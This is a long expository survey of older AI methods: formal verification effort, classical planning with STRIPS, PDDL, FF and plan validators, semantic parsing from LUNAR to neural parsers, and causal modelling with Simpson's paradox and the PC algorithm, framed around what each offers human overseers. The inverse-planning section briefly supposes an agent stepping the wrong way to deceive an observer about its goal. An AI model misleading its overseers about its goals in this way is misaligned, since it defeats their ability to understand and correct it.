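From limited data, *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience* estimates that the effort of proof grows with the square of a program's size. Linux has about 40 million lines, some 4,000 times as many as seL4, so by this estimate its proof would take 16 million times as much work. Extrapolating this far from one small kernel is risky, and the effort also depends on a program's design. CompCert took only three person-years by Fisher and colleagues' figures, or six by the other estimate. One likely reason is that a compiler works in separate passes, each of which can have its own proof, while the parts of a kernel depend heavily on one another.

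Specifications vary just as much. A compiler's specification is short, because the output only has to behave as the original program does. The abstract specification of seL4 runs to 4,900 lines. It took about four person-months to write, but the team made some 300 changes to it in the first stage of the proof. Nobody can list every behaviour that users would want from a web browser, which has to deal with people and countless other systems.

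Proofs also need maintenance, as XCON's rules did. When the seL4 team added a simple operation, they designed and wrote it in a day and updated the proof in less than a week. Another change affected under 5% of the code but broke assumptions throughout the kernel, and repairing the proof took about a year of work, or 17% of the original effort. De Millo and colleagues were right that small edits can have large consequences, but wrong to doubt that the old proof would help. When a proof fails, the team can also see what an edit has broken before anyone runs the program. XCON's maintainers could not count on such early warning.

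Proving software correct does not guarantee that people will use it. Developers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified program for encrypting internet connections, but most of the industry stayed with the unverified OpenSSL, partly because switching would have meant rewriting the applications that used it. Tools that guarantee less have spread more easily. Facebook built a tool called Infer that checks each change to its apps in under ten minutes, and programmers must deal with any problems it finds before they can submit their code. Infer doesn't require anyone to write a proof, but it looks only for a few kinds of error, such as the use of a missing value.

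## Planning with explicit actions and goals, 1971–2018

Planning starts from a goal, a statement of what should be true at the end, whereas program verification starts from instructions that someone has already written. A program called a planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a described state to the goal. To do so, it needs a world model, a description of how each action changes the world.

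In *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) described a planner for a robot that moved between places and pushed objects. An earlier planner by Cordell Green treated the whole task as one theorem to prove, so it needed a separate statement for everything an action left unchanged, such as the position of a box when the robot moves. This is called the frame problem. STRIPS avoided most of it by listing only what each action changes and assuming that everything else stays the same.

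### A plan for three blocks

In the simplified version that later planners use, a state is a set of facts. An action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before it can happen, and it adds some facts and deletes others. In a valid plan, every action's preconditions are true when that action is taken, and all the goal facts are true at the end.

The field's standard example is the blocks world, in which a robot hand moves one block at a time. In a problem from lecture slides by UMBC, the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, block C is on B, and B is on A. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. We also need the facts that A is on the table, that C is clear (nothing is on it) and that the hand is empty. Six actions reach the goal:

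| Action | Preconditions, which the action then deletes | Facts it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lift C off B | C on B, C clear, hand empty | holding C, B clear |
| 2. Put C on the table | holding C | C on table, C clear, hand empty |
| 3. Lift B off A | B on A, B clear, hand empty | holding B, A clear |
| 4. Stack B on C | holding B, C clear | B on C, B clear, hand empty |
| 5. Pick up A | A on table, A clear, hand empty | holding A |
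| 6. Stack A on B | holding A, B clear | A on B, A clear, hand empty |

In this example, each action happens to delete exactly its own preconditions. In general the two lists can differ.

Since 1998 most planners have read their problems in a common language, PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). This is the action used in steps 1 and 3, adapted from Chalmers' *4 Op-blocks world*:

```
(:action unstack
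  :parameters (?block ?below)
  :precondition (and (hand-empty) (clear ?block)
                     (on ?block ?below))
  :effect (and (holding ?block) (clear ?below)
               (not (hand-empty)) (not (clear ?block))
               (not (on ?block ?below))))
```

The names with question marks stand for any two blocks, so nobody has to write a separate action for each pair.

### Why planning is hard in the worst case

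A planning problem with n true-or-false facts has up to 2ⁿ states, which are soon too many to search one by one. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and computer scientists generally assume that no method solves them quickly in every case.

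Planning needs little memory because a program can repeatedly split the problem in half. To find out whether a plan of up to 1,024 steps connects two states, it tries every possible halfway state and checks each half for a plan of up to 512 steps in the same way. It reuses the same memory for both halves, so it stores only about ten halfway states at a time, but it may take an extremely long time to finish. Planning remains PSPACE-complete even if every action has only two preconditions and two effects. Bylander called such results discouraging for planners meant to work on any kind of problem.

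They describe the worst case, though, and many practical problems are much easier. Anyone can solve a blocks problem by putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks. Hoffmann and Nebel (2001), in *The FF Planning System*, observed that almost all benchmark problems had similar shortcuts if the plan did not have to be the shortest possible. They designed their planner, FF, to exploit this.

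### Estimating the distance to the goal

FF uses heuristic search. It starts from the initial state, tries actions, and chooses which state to explore next by estimating the remaining distance to the goal. To get this estimate, it solves an easier version of the problem, called the delete relaxation, in which actions never delete facts. Because facts only accumulate, FF can find a plan for this version in polynomial time.

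In the relaxed three-block problem, the hand still counts as empty after it lifts C, so it can lift B immediately and step 2 is unnecessary. FF's estimate is therefore 5 steps, while the real plan needs 6. An older planner, HSP, estimated the cost of each goal separately and added the results. It would get 3 for "B on C" and 5 for "A on B", or 8, because it counts shared steps such as lifting C more than once.

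The estimate is useful even though it is slightly wrong. Once the hand has lifted C, it can put C on the table or back on B. The estimate is 4 if C goes on the table and 5 if it goes back, so the search continues from the state with C on the table. After that, the estimate drops by one with each correct step.

FF was the most successful fully automatic planner at the 2000 International Planning Competition, but ignoring deletions can also mislead it. In the relaxed version of large blocks problems, one hand can in effect hold many blocks at once, and FF solved only about two thirds of the harder set. The planner System R solved every problem in that set, although it took 892 seconds on one that FF solved in 1.27 seconds.

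Fast Downward, which entered the competition in 2004, takes deletions into account by looking at which parts of a problem depend on which others. For example, moving a parcel depends on where the truck is, but moving the truck doesn't depend on the parcel. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2006) explains that the planner follows these dependencies down from the goal until only simple searches remain, then uses the result as its estimate.

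*Planner Museum* (Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues, 2026) measured the field's progress by rerunning 29 competition planners on the same modern computers, using 42 kinds of problem and a limit of 30 minutes per problem. The best planner from 1998 solved 42 problems in total, and FF solved 537. No planner beat FF's total until 2008, when LAMA, which also uses FF's estimate, solved 644. The best planner from 2018 solved 926, and the best from 2023 solved 953. Faster hardware cannot explain these gains. However, System R still beats almost all the newer planners on one kind of problem introduced in 2008.

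### What an overseer can check

A planner pursues only the goal it is given, so an overseer can read that goal directly. Each step also has a reason that anyone can check. For example, putting block C on the table empties the hand, which must be empty to lift block B. These explanations cite the action descriptions but don't explain why they hold, just as MYCIN's explanations cited its rules without justifying them.

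People can also forbid certain states. Suppose C is fragile and must never touch the table. Once the hand lifts C, it can only put C back on B, so no plan exists. A planner that searches every reachable state will report this instead of breaking the rule, and people can then decide whether to change the goal or the rule.

Checking a plan is much easier than finding one, because a validator only has to go through the steps once, whoever or whatever produced them. *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) describes a validator that checked several thousand plans for the 2002 competition. VAL also accepts plans written by people and suggests repairs for any flaws it finds. It would reject the plan on the UMBC slides, even though the plan looks right to a human reader. The slides leave out the fact that A is on the table, so step 5 has a precondition that nothing makes true.

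VAL can also check conditions that must hold throughout an action, such as a spacecraft's battery staying above a minimum charge. Howey and colleagues discuss, for example, the condition that t⁴ − 3t + 1 must stay above 0 from t = 0 to t = 3. The value is 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but about −0.44 at t = 0.5, so checking only the start and end would miss the violation. VAL therefore has to work out where such a formula crosses zero.

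In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) found that the plan validator VAL accepted some faulty plans. They wrote a new validator for part of PDDL and used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that it follows their definition of a valid plan. It ran about as fast as VAL. Their definition of applying an action takes 3 lines, while the corresponding code in VAL takes 75, so the definition is much easier for people to examine.

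Actions need precise definitions because small differences can change the result. Suppose a robot at place *a* carries out the action "go from *a* to *a*", which both adds and deletes the fact that it is at *a*. Hoffmann and Nebel's definition applies additions before deletions, so the robot ends up with no location. Abdulaziz and Lammich apply deletions first, so it stays at *a*.

Even a validator that has been proved correct can't check whether the world model is right. In the example that Nilsson and Fikes used to explain STRIPS, the robot has to move object B to a new place and get object C away from where it is. The plan is to push C to where B is, then push B to its destination. The plan is valid because the model doesn't rule out two objects being in the same place. If there is only room for one, the plan will fail.

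### Inferring a goal from actions

Sometimes an overseer can see what an agent does, but nobody has written down its goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed in *Action understanding as inverse planning* that people infer goals in such cases by running planning backwards, asking which goal would make the observed actions sensible.

The calculation starts from the assumption that an agent usually, but not always, chooses efficient actions. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(−βc), where c is the total cost of taking that action and then continuing by the best route. The number β says how reliably the agent chooses well. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal:

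P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with goal A three steps to its left and goal B three steps to its right. Each step costs 1, β is 1, and both goals are equally likely at first. The agent steps right. If its goal is B, stepping right leads to a total cost of 3 and stepping left to a total of 5, so the probability of stepping right is e⁻³/(e⁻³ + e⁻⁵), or about 0.88. If its goal is A, the probability of stepping right is about 0.12. After this step, the probability that its goal is B is 0.88 × 0.5 / (0.88 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.5) = 0.88. A second step to the right raises this to 0.88²/(0.88² + 0.12²), or about 0.98.

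Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a maze and asked them which of three marked goals it was heading for. A version of their inverse planning model that allowed the goal to change along the way correlated with people's answers at 0.97. A much simpler rule, that the goal is whatever the dot last moved towards, reached 0.96, so the high correlation alone is weak evidence for inverse planning.

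Cases in which earlier moves mattered are more telling. In some animations, the dot went around a wall instead of through a gap that would have been a shortcut to B. Its latest moves fitted A and B equally well, but people thought A was nearly twice as likely. Unlike the simple rule, inverse planning predicts this preference.

The experiment tested whether the model matches human judgement in small mazes, not whether it finds an agent's true goal. The method needs a list of possible goals and cannot discover one that is missing from it. It also assumes that the agent is not trying to mislead anyone. If an agent in the corridor wanted A but took two steps to the right to deceive an observer, the calculation would still give B a probability of 98%.

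### Whether planning failed at its own task

Planning researchers claimed that one general program could solve many kinds of problem if people gave it a world model and a goal. That idea has not been refuted. Bylander's theorem is strong evidence that no program can do this quickly in every case, but planners have become much better at the problems researchers set them. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used the planner LAMA as the baseline for testing three leading language models.

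Planning lost attention because the problems that made neural networks famous came without a world model. An Atari game gives a program a screen of coloured dots and a score. A planner can't start until someone has specified which facts the dots represent and how each joystick movement changes those facts. Photographs and ordinary sentences don't come with lists of facts and actions either. Neural networks could learn directly from this material, but planners couldn't attempt these problems without a model. Planning continued as a specialist field, and its main conference received 397 submissions this year, according to ICAPS's *Preface* (2026).

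Needing a hand-written model is arguably a real failing and not just bad luck. Nilsson and Fikes wanted a problem solver for robots, and they stressed that a robot needs a far larger and more general world model than a puzzle solver does. If people have to write that model, they still do much of the hard work, as they did with expert systems. Goals can be just as hard to write down. Howey and colleagues acknowledge that in many real cases only people can draw up the initial plan, sometimes because the goals are political, ambiguous, secret or likely to change.

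This argument shows that planning alone would not produce capable robots, but it does not undermine the narrower claim about what a planner can do once it has a model. People can forbid a state or check a plan because the model is written down, so replacing it with a learned model they can't read would give up much of planning's value for oversight.

Researchers are therefore trying to build programs that learn models people can still read. A paper on learning descriptions of actions from sequences of images won the best-paper award at ICAPS in 2026. If this research succeeds, people will no longer have to write every precondition and effect themselves, but they will have to check that the learned ones are correct.

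## Turning sentences into executable logic, 1972–2019

A planner needs its goal in a formal language, but people usually express what they want in ordinary sentences. Semantic parsing translates a sentence into a logical form, which expresses its meaning in a formal language that a computer can execute. Researchers have used it to let people search databases, direct robots and change calendars in plain English.

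### From a question to an answer

To translate "Which states border Texas?", a parser needs a lexicon that lists what each word means and what it can combine with. This one is adapted from *Learning to Map Sentences to Logical Form* (Zettlemoyer and Collins, 2005), where λx introduces a description of things x, and ∧ means "and".

| Word | Combines with | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| which | a noun, then a verb phrase | λf.λg.λx. f(x) ∧ g(x) |
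| states | | λx. state(x) |
| border | a name | λy.λx. borders(x, y) |
| Texas | | texas |

The parser combines neighbouring words in three steps:

1. "Border" combines with "Texas", which fills in y. This gives λx. borders(x, texas), or "things that border Texas".
2. "Which" combines with "states", which fills in f. This gives λg.λx. state(x) ∧ g(x), which still needs a second description.
3. "Border Texas" fills in g. This gives λx. state(x) ∧ borders(x, texas).

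The last line is the logical form. It describes everything that is a state and borders Texas. A program called an executor can now look for such things in a table:

| Place | State? | Borders Texas? |
|---|---|---|
| Kansas | yes | no |
| Louisiana | yes | yes |
| Mexico | no | yes |
| Oklahoma | yes | yes |

The answer, Louisiana and Oklahoma, is incomplete because the table leaves out Arkansas and New Mexico, but the logical form is correct and will give the full answer once someone adds those rows. *Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding* (Liang, 2016) traces this separation of understanding from world knowledge to formal semantics, the logical study of meaning. Semantic parsing also took from formal semantics the principle of compositionality, that the meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its parts, which is why a small lexicon can handle a huge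 number of questions.

### Moon rocks and hand-written rules

Woods and colleagues built LUNAR in the early 1970s so that geologists could ask about the chemistry of the Apollo 11 moon rocks. A geologist could type "What is the average concentration of aluminum in high-alkali rocks?" without knowing that the database called aluminum AL203 and the rocks TYPEAS. LUNAR turned each request into a short program, such as this one from Woods (1977), in *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering*:

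```
(FOR EVERY X1 / (SEQ SAMPLES) :
    (CONTAIN X1 OVERALL SILICON) ;
    (PRINTOUT X1))
```

It goes through all the samples and prints the name of each one that contains silicon.

In a 1971 demonstration, LUNAR answered 78% of questions correctly. Another 12% failed because of clerical errors, such as mistakes in its dictionary, and 10% because of real problems in analysing the sentence. People phrased their questions freely, but the results cover only questions about the database's contents and exclude comparatives, which LUNAR could not yet handle. Geologists never used it in their regular work, which would have been a more demanding test.

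LUNAR relied on a hand-written grammar and a dictionary of about 3,500 words. According to Liang, systems like this became harder to extend beyond their narrow subjects. When statistical methods took over language research in the early 1990s, much of the field gave up hand-written rules and the goal of full understanding, and turned to more limited tasks such as sorting documents and labelling parts of speech. Semantic parsing therefore first lost attention long before neural networks dominated the field.

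### Learning a grammar from examples

A smaller group kept working on semantic parsing but had programs learn the rules. Their main benchmark was GeoQuery, a set of questions about US geography, each paired with a correct database query. Undergraduates who knew the database only slightly wrote the first 250 questions (Thompson and Mooney 2003, *A Database Query Application*). The database held about 800 facts. The collection later grew to 880 questions, some deeply nested. One example from MacCartney is "what rivers flow through states that border the state with the largest population?"

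*Comparative Results on Using Inductive Logic Programming for Corpus-based Parser Construction* (Zelle and Mooney, 1996) describes CHILL, an early program that learned from these pairs. CHILL starts with a parser that can take almost any step at any time, and learns when each step is appropriate. In "the man ate the pasta", for example, the step that marks a noun as the one doing the action is correct at only one point. From such examples, CHILL might learn that the noun must belong to a group containing "man", "boy" and "girl". The program forms this group itself, but a person can easily see that its members are all living things, so learned rules can be as readable as hand-written ones. CHILL's parsers also outperformed Geobase, a hand-built system for the same geography database.

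Zettlemoyer and Collins's program learned the lexicon too. For each training question, it paired every stretch of words with every piece of meaning that might be part of the logical form. Many pairs were nonsense, such as "borders" meaning Idaho. The program then kept only the pairs used in its best correct analysis, which reduced the average number per question from 394 to about 5.

Some words have several legitimate entries. For example, "New York" can be a city or a state. The program gives each entry a weight, and the probability of an analysis is proportional to e raised to the sum of its weights. If the sums are 1 for the state and −1 for the city, the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12. Training adjusts the weights to make the correct logical forms more likely.

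The parser produced a completely correct logical form for 79.3% of 280 test questions. It produced nothing for about 18% of the questions, and 96% of the logical forms it did produce were correct.

### Learning from answers alone

Only an expert can write a logical form for each training question, but many people can supply the answer. A program can learn from those answers by running many candidate logical forms and favouring the ones that give the right answer. In one of Liang's examples, four candidates have probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, and only the middle two give the right answer. Training then pushes the probabilities towards 0, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.

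The risk is that a wrong reading can also give the right answer. If a parser takes "the largest state" to mean "the northernmost state", it will answer "Alaska", and training will reinforce the mistake, at least until another question exposes it.

Cheaper training data made much larger databases practical. *Semantic Parsing on Freebase from Question-Answer Pairs* (Berant, Chou and colleagues, 2013) used Freebase, a database with 596 million facts and 19,000 kinds of property. The program matched phrases on the web to properties that linked the same things. For example, it could connect "born in" to the place-of-birth property because both link Barack Obama to Honolulu. Some questions barely mention the property, so for "What government does Chile have?" the program tried every property that can link a country to a form of government.

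The new parser scored 62% on an existing set of Freebase questions, compared with 59% for the best earlier parser. Berant and colleagues also collected a more realistic set of questions from Google's search suggestions, on which the parser scored only 31.4%.

### Neural networks replace the grammar

*Language to Logical Form with Neural Attention* (Dong and Lapata, 2016) treats semantic parsing as translation. One neural network turns the question into lists of numbers, and another writes the logical form one symbol at a time. At each step, an attention mechanism gives more weight to the words in the question that seem most relevant. A second version writes the outermost part of the logical form first and then fills in the parts inside brackets. Neither version needs a hand-built lexicon or grammar, and the same design worked for questions about geography, jobs and flights.

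*Data Recombination for Neural Semantic Parsing* (Jia and Liang, 2016) used a similar network that could also copy names such as "Iowa" from the question. It also brought back a grammar to create extra training examples. The grammar can combine "what states border texas?" and "what is the highest mountain in ohio?" into "what is the highest mountain in texas?", along with the matching logical form.

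The table compares these networks on GeoQuery with Zettlemoyer and Collins's parser and three later non-neural parsers, by Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2011), Liang and colleagues (2011), and Zhao and Huang (2015).

| Parser | Neural network? | GeoQuery accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zettlemoyer and Collins | no | 79.3% |
| Kwiatkowski and colleagues | no | 88.6% |
| Liang and colleagues, with some word meanings supplied | no | 91.1% |
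| Zhao and Huang | no | 88.9% |
| Dong and Lapata, symbol by symbol | yes | 84.6% |
| Dong and Lapata, outermost part first | yes | 87.1% |
| Jia and Liang, original examples only | yes | 85.0% |
| Jia and Liang, with grammar-made examples | yes | 89.3% |

Small differences between these scores mean little. Dong and Lapata required their networks to produce exactly the expected logical form, while Jia and Liang required only the right answer. Jia and Liang's lead over Zhao and Huang was one question out of 280, and their model needed a grammar to achieve it. Liang and colleagues' older parser, which learned from answers alone, had the highest score.

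The gap was much larger on Overnight, a newer benchmark covering eight subjects. The best earlier parser averaged 58.8%, while Jia and Liang's network reached 75.8% without examples generated by a grammar and 77.5% with them. Jia and Liang note that Overnight has so few possible logical forms that the task resembles choosing from a list. Neural networks were not more accurate on every benchmark. Their more general advantage was that researchers no longer had to engineer a parser for each subject.

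These accuracy scores also count a missing answer and a wrong answer as equally bad. The difference matters for oversight because a wrong answer is more dangerous if someone acts on it. Zettlemoyer and Collins's parser produced no logical form when it could not analyse a question, whereas a network will write something for almost any input.

### Whether the networks had learned the rules

A grammar applies to a new word as soon as the lexicon lists it. If the invented word "dax" is listed as a verb, the rule for "twice" gives a meaning to "dax twice". In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn conjectured that neural networks could not generalise in this way. *Generalization without systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a test in which a network translates commands into actions, such as "jump twice" into JUMP JUMP.

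Lake and Baroni divided the commands into training and test sets in several ways. The networks were almost perfect when the division was random, but did very poorly when the test required longer sequences of actions than the training examples. They also did very poorly on commands that combined "jump" with other words when the training examples included "jump" only by itself, even though those examples contained "walk", "run" and "look" in many combinations. The near-perfect score on the random division was therefore no evidence that the networks had learned the rules.

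Other researchers questioned whether the "jump" test was fair. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) points out that the networks had memorised real patterns in the training data, where "jump" never combined with other words. In *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), Loula and colleagues instead tested new arrangements of familiar words, such as "jump around right". The networks generalised considerably better, but still failed when they had to infer a general rule.

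By 2019, a network that processed grammar and word meaning separately did substantially better on the "jump" test. Convolutional networks, another common type, also improved, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that their errors followed no consistent pattern, which suggests that they had not fully mastered any of the rules. All these networks learned only from SCAN's commands. Current language models train on vast amounts of text and easily handle a command like "dax twice", so the early failures did not reveal a permanent limit of neural networks.

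### Answers without a logical form

The neural parsers of 2016 still wrote a logical form, which a separate program ran on a database. A language model can skip both steps. If someone asks which states border Texas, it can write the four names directly.

This second change had different causes from the first. Skipping the logical form also removes the need for a database, and no suitable database exists for most questions people ask. Question-answering systems of the 1990s had already moved in this direction by combining a shallow analysis of the question with large collections of text. Even with the hundreds of millions of facts in Freebase, Berant and colleagues' parser could not answer most everyday questions.

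The usual scoring method also gave researchers no reason to keep the logical form, since a readable query earned no credit of its own. Thompson and Mooney counted only whether the final answer was right, because they thought partial measures didn't capture how useful a system was.

It does have value for an overseer. Zettlemoyer and Collins's parser learned that "the largest" refers to size, which in GeoQuery means land area. For "What is the largest state?" it should therefore produce

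arg max(λx. state(x), λx. size(x))

where "arg max" picks the state with the greatest size, and the answer is Alaska. A user who meant population can see the misunderstanding, replace "size" with "population" and run the query again to get California. A user who sees only the word "Alaska" may never notice that the question had two meanings.

Commands make this more important. One of Liang's examples is "Cancel all my meetings after 4pm tomorrow," which could mean only tomorrow's meetings after 4pm or every meeting from then on. Before the system deleted anything, a logical form would show which meaning it had chosen.

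Replacing the grammar with a neural network preserves this check. Dong and Lapata found that their network sometimes ignored words in longer questions, and a careful reader could spot such an omission in the logical form. But the reader could no longer trace the mistake to a faulty lexicon entry and correct it. Dropping the logical form removes the check. The check also requires someone who can read the notation, and it doesn't test whether the database is accurate.

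### A loss on benchmarks, or a failure on open language

Semantic parsing is arguably the clearest case of a research line losing on benchmarks, because parsers with and without neural networks answered the same questions, while program verification and planning lost attention without a direct comparison. Only the Overnight benchmark shows a decisive loss, though, and the winning neural network also produced logical forms, so the loss was for the older ways of producing them.

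The stronger objection to the older methods is that hand-written grammars could not keep up with open language. Even Zettlemoyer and Collins's program, which learned its lexicon, depended on hand-written templates for new entries. It could not analyse "Through which states does the Mississippi run" because no template allowed for "through" at the start of the sentence. Web users also ask questions such as "What is Italy money?", which leaves out the relation between the two nouns. Each such gap requires another rule, much as Cyc always needed another entry. Decades of work on hand-written grammars nearly refute the claim that people could write enough rules for unrestricted English.

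Logical forms themselves are still useful when a request concerns a known database or a fixed set of actions, and developers now use language models to write them.

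## Modelling causes instead of correlations, 1988–2020

A semantic parser can answer only questions whose answers can be computed from its database. If a hospital records every operation, a program can look up how often open surgery succeeded, but not whether more patients would recover if surgeons always chose it, because surgeons have never done that. Researchers in causal modelling answer such questions by writing down which things influence which and combining these assumptions with data.

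The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed much of this approach. In 1988 he published a rule for telling from a diagram which variables should be statistically unrelated, and in the 1990s he extended these diagrams to cover the effects of actions. His methods spread through medicine and social science but remained marginal in machine learning.

### Equations with a direction

Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, starts from the equation y = βx + u, which the geneticist Sewall Wright might have written in the 1920s. Here x is the severity of a disease, y is the severity of a symptom, and u is everything else that affects the symptom. Rearranging the equation gives x = (y − u)/β, which seems to suggest that treating the symptom would cure the disease. Wright therefore added an arrow from the disease to the symptom.

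A structural causal model is a set of such one-way equations, each saying how one variable is produced by its causes. For patients with kidney stones, it might look like this:

```
size      := f(u1)
treatment := g(size, u2)
result    := h(size, treatment, u3)
```

Doctors consider the size of the stone when they choose a treatment, and both size and treatment affect the result. The model's main claims are that some influences do not exist. For example, treatment is missing from the first line because an operation cannot change how big the stone was beforehand. The model also assumes that the background factors u1, u2 and u3 are unrelated. Researchers can use the model without knowing the functions f, g and h.

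An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside the model. To represent a policy of always using open surgery, we replace the second line with "treatment := open surgery" and leave the other two unchanged. Pearl writes this as do(treatment = open surgery). Looking at patients who happened to have open surgery is different, because the second line still determines which patients get it.

### Two operations for kidney stones

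A 1986 study of London hospitals compared open surgery for kidney stones with keyhole surgery, in which the surgeon removes the stone through a small incision. Each group had 350 patients.

| Successful operations | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |
| Keyhole surgery | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

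Keyhole surgery did better overall, but open surgery did better for both small and large kidney stones. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. It arose because large stones are harder to treat, and they made up 75% of the open-surgery cases but only 23% of the keyhole cases.

The adjustment formula corrects for this by giving both treatments the same mix of patients:

P(success | do(treatment)) = Σ P(success | treatment, size) × P(size)

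The sum runs over the two sizes. Of the 700 patients, 51% had small stones and 49% had large ones. Gutmann (2025), in *Actions and their Effects*, works out the results:

- **Open surgery:** 0.931 × 0.510 + 0.730 × 0.490 = 0.833
- **Keyhole surgery:** 0.867 × 0.510 + 0.688 × 0.490 = 0.779

If the model is right, open surgery would succeed for about 83% of all patients and keyhole surgery for about 78%, the reverse of the raw comparison.

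The numbers alone do not justify this correction. Suppose the two middle columns had instead recorded light or heavy bleeding during the operation, and doctors had chosen treatments at random. Bleeding would then be an effect of the treatment, and adjusting for it would hide part of the harm that open surgery does. With the same figures, the raw comparison would be correct and keyhole surgery would be better.

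Pearl's back-door criterion determines which variables are enough to adjust for. The treatment must not affect any of them, and together they must block every "back-door" path, meaning every route between treatment and result that begins with an arrow into the treatment. Here the only such path runs through stone size. Pearl warns against the common practice of adjusting for everything measured before treatment, because some of those variables can add bias.

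Unmeasured variables are a harder problem. Bottou (2018), in *Confounding*, points out that the availability of an experienced surgeon could have affected both the choice of operation and its success, and might reverse the conclusion again. Hospitals could rule this out by assigning treatments at random, so that nothing else influenced which treatment a patient received. Without an experiment, more data of the same kind would not help, which limits what scaling can achieve with purely observational data. As Pearl notes, a conclusion can depend just as heavily on its causal assumptions after a million cases as after a hundred.

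### What would have happened to one patient

A counterfactual describes what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. To calculate one, we use what did happen to learn about the background factors, replace an equation as before, and compute the new result.

Take a patient with a large stone whose keyhole surgery failed. Would open surgery have worked? Suppose the background factor u3 is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and keyhole surgery succeeds on large stones when u3 is below 0.69. This patient's u3 must therefore be at least 0.69. Two possible rules for open surgery both match its 73% success rate:

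- **Open surgery succeeds when u3 is below 0.73.** It would have worked only if u3 was between 0.69 and 0.73, which has a probability of 0.04/0.31, or about 13%.
- **Open surgery succeeds when u3 is above 0.27.** It would certainly have worked.

No trial could tell these rules apart, because nobody can give the same patient both operations under identical conditions. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* proves more generally that, without extra assumptions, observations almost never settle what an intervention would do, and experiments almost never settle every counterfactual.

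### Recovering a diagram from data

Researchers in causal discovery try to infer the causal diagram from data instead of having a person supply it. One of the oldest methods is the PC algorithm, which Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour introduced in 1991. The initials stand for their first names.

Suppose we have daily records of rain, a sprinkler on a random timer, and whether the grass is wet. The algorithm begins by linking every pair of variables, without arrows, and then removes links:

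1. It tests each pair for a statistical relationship. Rain and the sprinkler are unrelated, so it removes their link.
2. It tests the remaining pairs again among days on which the third variable has the same value. Rain and wet grass are still related, and so are the sprinkler and wet grass, so both links stay.
3. It looks for arrows. If wet grass caused rain and the sprinkler, or passed an influence from one to the other, those two would normally be related. They are not, so both arrows must point into the grass: rain → wet grass ← sprinkler.

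Now replace the sprinkler with a record of whether the path across the lawn is slippery. All three pairs are related, but rain tells us nothing more about slipperiness once we know whether the grass is wet. The algorithm removes the link between rain and slipperiness, and three diagrams remain:

- rain → wet grass → slippery path
- rain ← wet grass ← slippery path
- rain ← wet grass → slippery path

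All three diagrams predict the same statistical relationships, so those relationships can't show which diagram is right, however many observations are collected. The diagrams do differ in what they predict about actions. For example, wetting the grass with a hose would bring rain according to the last diagram but not the first. The PC algorithm returns the two links without arrows, and someone who knows about weather has to choose between the diagrams.

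Even this partial answer requires strong assumptions. *A fast PC algorithm for high dimensional causal discovery with multi-core PCs* (2015) defines three of them:

- **Causal Markov condition.** Once we know a variable's direct causes, it is unrelated to everything except its own effects.
- **Causal sufficiency.** The data include every common cause of two measured variables. A study of kidney stones that omitted their size would violate this.
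- **Faithfulness.** Variables are unrelated only when the diagram requires it, never by coincidence.

The algorithm also assumes that no chain of causes loops back on itself and that its statistical tests give the right answers.

Faithfulness can fail when two effects cancel out. Suppose exercise reduces weight directly but also makes people eat more, which increases their weight by the same amount. Exercise and weight then look unrelated, so the algorithm removes the link between them. By the reasoning in step 3, it also concludes that weight causes eating, which is backwards. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but with limited data a near-cancellation looks the same. *Algebraic Statistics in Practice* (2019) describes this as a limitation when there are many variables, because the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with their number.

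Later methods can sometimes determine which way a causal link runs when earlier methods could not. According to *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), they do so by making further assumptions about how causes produce effects and about the random variation in the data.

### Why prediction seldom rewarded causal knowledge

A program that only has to predict may do better by ignoring causes. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give a mathematical example that we can adapt to a disease. Exposure to a toxin causes the disease, and the disease causes a symptom:

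- disease = exposure + random variation (variance 10)
- symptom = disease + random variation (variance 1)

Exposure also has a variance of 10. Predicting the disease from exposure alone gives an average squared error of 10. The best formula that uses both measurements is roughly 0.09 × exposure + 0.91 × symptom, with an error of only 0.9. This formula scores much better on a benchmark drawn from the same patients, although it relies mainly on the symptom, which is an effect of the disease.

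Now suppose a hospital gives everyone a drug that reduces the symptom to 0 without affecting the disease. The winning formula's error rises to about 18, while the error of the formula based on exposure stays at 10. Only a test that included such a change would reveal this weakness.

Most benchmarks did not test models on data that differed systematically from their training data. Developers usually shuffle their data before dividing it into training and test sets, which makes the two sets very similar. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, both sets contain a similar mix of writers, although the original data kept different groups of writers apart. If most photographs of cows show green pastures, a network can score well on a shuffled test by recognising grass, and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

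Arjovsky and colleagues also suggest a more favourable explanation for the success of ordinary training. In many image benchmarks, people look at each picture and write the label, so the picture causes the label. That relationship tends to be stable, and ordinary training can learn it. Arjovsky and colleagues expect ordinary training to have more trouble when the label comes from elsewhere, for example when a network must predict a biopsy result from an X-ray.

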